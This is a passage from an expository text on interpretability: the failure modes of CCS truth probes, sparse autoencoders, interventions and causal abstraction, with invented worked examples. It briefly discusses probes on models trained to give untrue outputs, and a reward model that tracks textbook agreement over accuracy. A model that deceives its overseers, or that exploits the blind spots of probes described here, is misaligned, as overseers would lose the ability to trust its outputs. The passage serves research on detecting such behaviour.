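Even if the sides are named correctly, the probe might track something other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the feature and 0 if it does not. Define a probe by p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The two probabilities add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is also zero. The probe's answer is the average of h(q) and 1 − (1 − h(q)), which is h(q).

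The table compares a perfect probe for truth with a probe that detects whether the question mentions an animal. Each entry gives p⁺ and then p⁻.

| Question | Truth probe | Animal probe |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are dogs reptiles? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 7 an even number? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Every entry has a loss of zero. The animal probe outputs "yes" whenever there is an animal, and it is correct on these questions half the time.

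A second theorem shows that any probe, even an imperfect one, can be changed to give any chosen list of answers at exactly the same corrected loss. Replacing p with 1 − p leaves the loss for a question unchanged, and this can be done for each question separately. For ten questions, there are 1,024 possible lists of answers.

CCS leaves much more freedom than Bao and colleagues found for two-class pair labels, where the only freedom is to swap the two classes across the whole collection. Their pairs link different animals, so calling one cat a dog affects every pair that contains that cat. In CCS, each pair links two answers to the same question, and the loss doesn't link different questions. Comparisons of answers to a single prompt also don't link different prompts, so they leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

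Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems do not show that training will find these probes or that a linear probe can express them. A linear probe can only find a feature that the model's activations encode linearly. So whether CCS finds truth depends on the model and the prompt as well as on the logic of negation.

Subtracting the averages does not prevent the problem. Suppose half the texts end with "banana" and half with "shed". Suppose also that one coordinate of the activations is +1 for "Yes" with "banana" or "No" with "shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. This coordinate averages zero over the "Yes" texts and over the "No" texts, so subtracting the averages leaves it unchanged. A probe that reads it will sort the questions by "banana" and "shed". A coordinate for truth would have the same form, with correct answers of "yes" and "no" in place of the two words, so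 a correction that removed every such coordinate would also remove the one for truth.

### What the probes found in practice

Farquhar and colleagues tried the banana example on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using movie reviews. When they added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each review, CCS and two standard methods of finding patterns without labels fell to 50% accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones, the same as guessing. The standard methods detected the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights.

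In a more realistic test, each text included the opinion of a character called Alice, chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In another test, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies but stayed accurate on other topics. The two standard methods were mostly unaffected. Probes trained on correct answers did well in all the experiments.

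The probes in the first Alice experiment may not have represented Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that they might only have detected whether two words in the text were the same. For example, the words match when Alice thinks a review is "positive" and the text ends with "positive". The results are equally consistent with a feature that tracks opinions and one that tracks repeated words.

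Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, help explain why CCS often works anyway. On five datasets where CCS normally does well, they trained probes with each part of the loss removed in turn. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the term that rewards confidence, but between 60% and 70% with only the term that penalizes probabilities in a pair for not summing to one. The confidence term favors directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in well-made pairs one of those directions often corresponds to truth.

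Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency matters only relative to how much the activations vary. Readings of 0.01 and 0.01 for the two answers add up to nearly zero, but only because both are tiny. Readings of 5.0 and −4.8 have a larger sum, yet they are much better evidence that the direction separates the answers. Searching for relative consistency was about as accurate as CCS, and its results did not depend on random starting weights. The datasets on which CCS was unreliable were those whose pairs differed in more than one feature.

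*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that a CCS probe favors whichever feature varies most between the two answers. But sometimes that feature is truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) tested models trained to give untrue outputs in certain contexts. Probes on the middle layers, whether trained with or without labels, generalized from the truthful contexts to the untruthful ones.

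More recent tests are less encouraging. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) added distractions to math problems for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation changed it by at most 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense by at most 2.

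The researchers also used political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers followed political leaning. When it asked about accuracy, all but one type of method still followed political leaning more closely. Because the two labels were uncorrelated, the researchers could tell which property a probe had found. Without both sets of labels, they might have mistaken a probe for political leaning for a probe for truth.

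### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for many features at once and use no labels or pairs. They approximate each activation vector x as a sum of directions from a long list:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m.

Each direction d has length one, and its strength f is zero or positive. In a common version, training minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus λ(f₁ + … + f_m), where λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so a photograph might activate only a few dozen of several thousand features.

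The order of the features is arbitrary, because swapping two directions along with their strengths leaves the sum and the penalty unchanged. Researchers name the features afterward, usually by looking at the inputs that activate each one most. If the strongest examples of a feature are all photographs of Ana in her green glasses, the names "Ana" and "green glasses" fit them equally well.

The features depend partly on the settings. Suppose a network represents a red circle by adding a vector for "red" to a vector for "circle", both of length one and at right angles. Two features could reproduce the sum with strengths of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for "red circle" could reproduce it with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors the "red circle" feature, even though the network combines color and shape by addition.

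If there are three colors and three shapes, a list of nine features can include one for every combination. A list of six can still reproduce all nine combinations, using three features for colors and three for shapes. A researcher who chooses the longer list might report that the network represents red circles, while one who chooses the shorter list might report that it represents redness.

Two runs with the same settings can also differ. Suppose a list has one feature for each of three colors and three shapes, plus one spare. The spare could go to any of the nine combinations. If all the combinations are equally common, each choice lowers the loss by the same amount, so the random starting weights can determine which one gets the spare. This is deduced from the loss, not observed in an experiment. Real activations are less symmetrical, but the example shows why a feature that appears in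 one run is weak evidence that the network has a matching part.

Sparse autoencoders can still be useful for finding candidates. A feature that responds strongly to green glasses would suggest a test that a researcher might not have considered. But finding the feature doesn't show that the network uses it, because the autoencoder's loss depends only on the activations, not on what later layers do with them.

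### Changing a state

An intervention changes an internal state and measures the effect on the output. It can therefore test the second of Harding's conditions for representation, that the system uses the information. Quigley and Maynard define the contribution of a mechanism M as

E[P(success with M on) − P(success with M off)],

where E is the average over a set of test inputs. If an incidental cue went along with the relevant property in training, they vary the cue independently in the test set.

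One of their examples is a small agent that learned to follow two-word commands such as "red west", which means the spot one step west of the red landmark. It followed seven of the eight possible commands. When the researchers stopped it from using the direction word, it failed on all seven, so the mechanism's contribution was 7/8, or 0.875.

This shows what the mechanism does now, but not why training kept it. The mechanism might have survived because it helped with something else. That history matters for a theory like Shea's, which ties content to the outcomes that maintained a behavior. Quigley and Maynard suggest studying the history by retraining with different rewards or by disabling the mechanism at different points during training. Even if a mechanism normally produces the behavior, disabling it can have no effect because a backup takes over.

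A successful probe does not necessarily show where to intervene, either. Schouten and Bloem distinguish between the direction that best separates true statements from false ones and the direction in which a representation would have to move to change from one to the other. Suppose changing a statement's truth moves its activations along (1, 0), while changing its topic moves them along (1, 1). A probe that ignores topic must use (1, −1), because that is at right angles to (1, 1). But moving by (1, −1) is the same as moving two steps along the truth direction and one step backward along the topic direction. An engineer who moved the activations along the probe's direction to change only a statement's truth would therefore change its topic too.

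### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests a whole explanation instead of a single state. The researcher proposes an algorithm and a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's steps. She then runs the network on one input, replaces the state for one step with the corresponding state from a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Suppose a network receives two letters, each coded as 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ. Its hidden layer has two units that copy the letters, and the next layer compares them. One explanation is that the first hidden unit stores the first letter. If a researcher runs the network on (0, 0) but replaces the first unit's value with its value from a run on (1, 0), the hidden layer becomes (1, 0) and the output is 1, as predicted.

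Another explanation is that the hidden layer has already compared the letters. The researcher maps "different" to any state in which the two units differ. To change "same" to "different", she keeps the second unit and sets the first to the opposite value. This also turns (0, 0) into (1, 0), and the output is 1. Both explanations pass every test of this kind, but only the first describes what the hidden layer does, because in the second the comparison happens in the researcher's mapping.

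One remedy is to allow only simple mappings. Requiring a linear mapping would rule out the second explanation, because whether the letters differ can't be read from either unit alone or from a weighted sum of the two with a cutoff. But the restriction could also rule out a correct explanation if a network stores some information in a more complicated way. Without any restriction, a layer that gives every input a distinct state and has room for many other states can be mapped to almost any algorithm with the right outputs. This resembles Newman's objection that a pattern can be found in any large enough set of things if the relation can be chosen freely.

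Several explanations can fit the same network even with linear mappings. Suppose a layer stores three numbers, a, b and c, and the next layer adds them in a single step. One algorithm adds a and b first, and another adds b and c first. Both a + b and b + c are linear combinations of the stored numbers, and changing either sum changes the output exactly as its algorithm predicts. The tests therefore can't distinguish between the two algorithms, even though the network follows neither.

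Causal abstraction can support the claim that a state plays a certain role in producing the output, but the name of that role comes from the researcher's algorithm. If every test input shows either Ana wearing green glasses or neither Ana nor green glasses, the result is the same whether the researcher calls a step "recognizes Ana" or "recognizes green glasses".

### Separating Ana from her glasses

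When two properties coincided in training, a researcher can combine these methods in a single test. The researcher builds inputs that separate the properties, measures the network's response, and then intervenes on the state that seems responsible. The examples here use invented results to illustrate the reasoning.

For the face network, she photographs Ana and other women with and without the same green glasses, keeping the lighting and background the same. She compares each new photograph with one of Ana's training photographs and records how often the network classifies the two as the same person.

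| | With the glasses | Without the glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 98% | 20% |
| Other women | 80% | 1% |

Putting on the glasses raises the rate by 78 or 79 points, while being Ana raises it by only 18 or 19, so the network responds mostly to the glasses and slightly to her face. The test uses only distances between vectors, so rotating the embedding doesn't change the result.

To intervene, the researcher calculates the average difference in an internal layer's activations between photographs of other women with and without the glasses. She subtracts this difference whenever someone is wearing them. As a check, she also tries subtracting a random vector of the same length, which should have little effect. Suppose subtracting the difference makes everyone match at the rate they did without glasses, 20% for Ana and 1% for the others.

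She can now use Quigley and Maynard's formula to calculate how much the state helps the network tell Ana from other women. When only Ana wears the glasses, as in training, the network is right about 98% of Ana's photographs and 99% of the others, an average of 98.5%. With the state removed, the average falls to 59.5%, so the state contributes 39 percentage points. When the four kinds of photograph are equally common, the glasses no longer distinguish Ana from the others, and the state doesn't help: the average is 59.25% with it and 59.5% without it.

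This settles what the network responds to, though not whether its region for Ana represents the glasses or misrepresents her.

### Separating accuracy from approval

The same approach works for the reward model whose raters checked medical answers against a textbook. The researcher collects questions the textbook answers correctly and others it answers incorrectly. The errors have to be ones the model could have learned, for example because other texts repeat them. Otherwise, a preference for accurate answers wouldn't show that the model ignores the textbook's errors.

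For each question, she writes a correct answer and an incorrect one that differ as little as possible in length and tone. When the textbook is wrong, the incorrect answer repeats its error. She then subtracts the incorrect answer's score from the correct answer's. Because both answers respond to the same prompt, the prompt's undetermined constant cancels.

Suppose the average difference is 2 where the textbook is right and −1 where it is wrong. If accuracy adds a to an answer's score and agreement with the textbook adds t, and these effects are the same for all the questions, then

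a + t = 2 and a − t = −1.

So a is 0.5 and t is 1.5. The score responds to accuracy, but three times as strongly to the textbook.

The researcher uses the same calculation to find a direction for the intervention. Let D₁ be the average difference in activations between correct and incorrect answers where the textbook is right, and D₂ the same difference where the textbook is wrong. If the effects also add up in the activations, accuracy contributes equally to D₁ and D₂, while the textbook's contribution changes sign, so half of D₁ − D₂ is the textbook's contribution. She finds this direction using half of the questions and removes it from the activations for the other half.

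If the score uses this direction only for the textbook, the difference in score between correct and incorrect answers should become about 0.5 for both kinds of question. If the difference falls to zero for both, the intervention has also removed the score's response to accuracy. If the difference doesn't change, either the score doesn't use the information in this direction, or the model has another source for that information.

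Even with the expected result, the score could just as well represent the raters' approval as agreement with this particular textbook, because the raters approved of whatever agreed with the book. To tell which it represents, the researcher would need comparisons on similar questions from raters who had used a different source.
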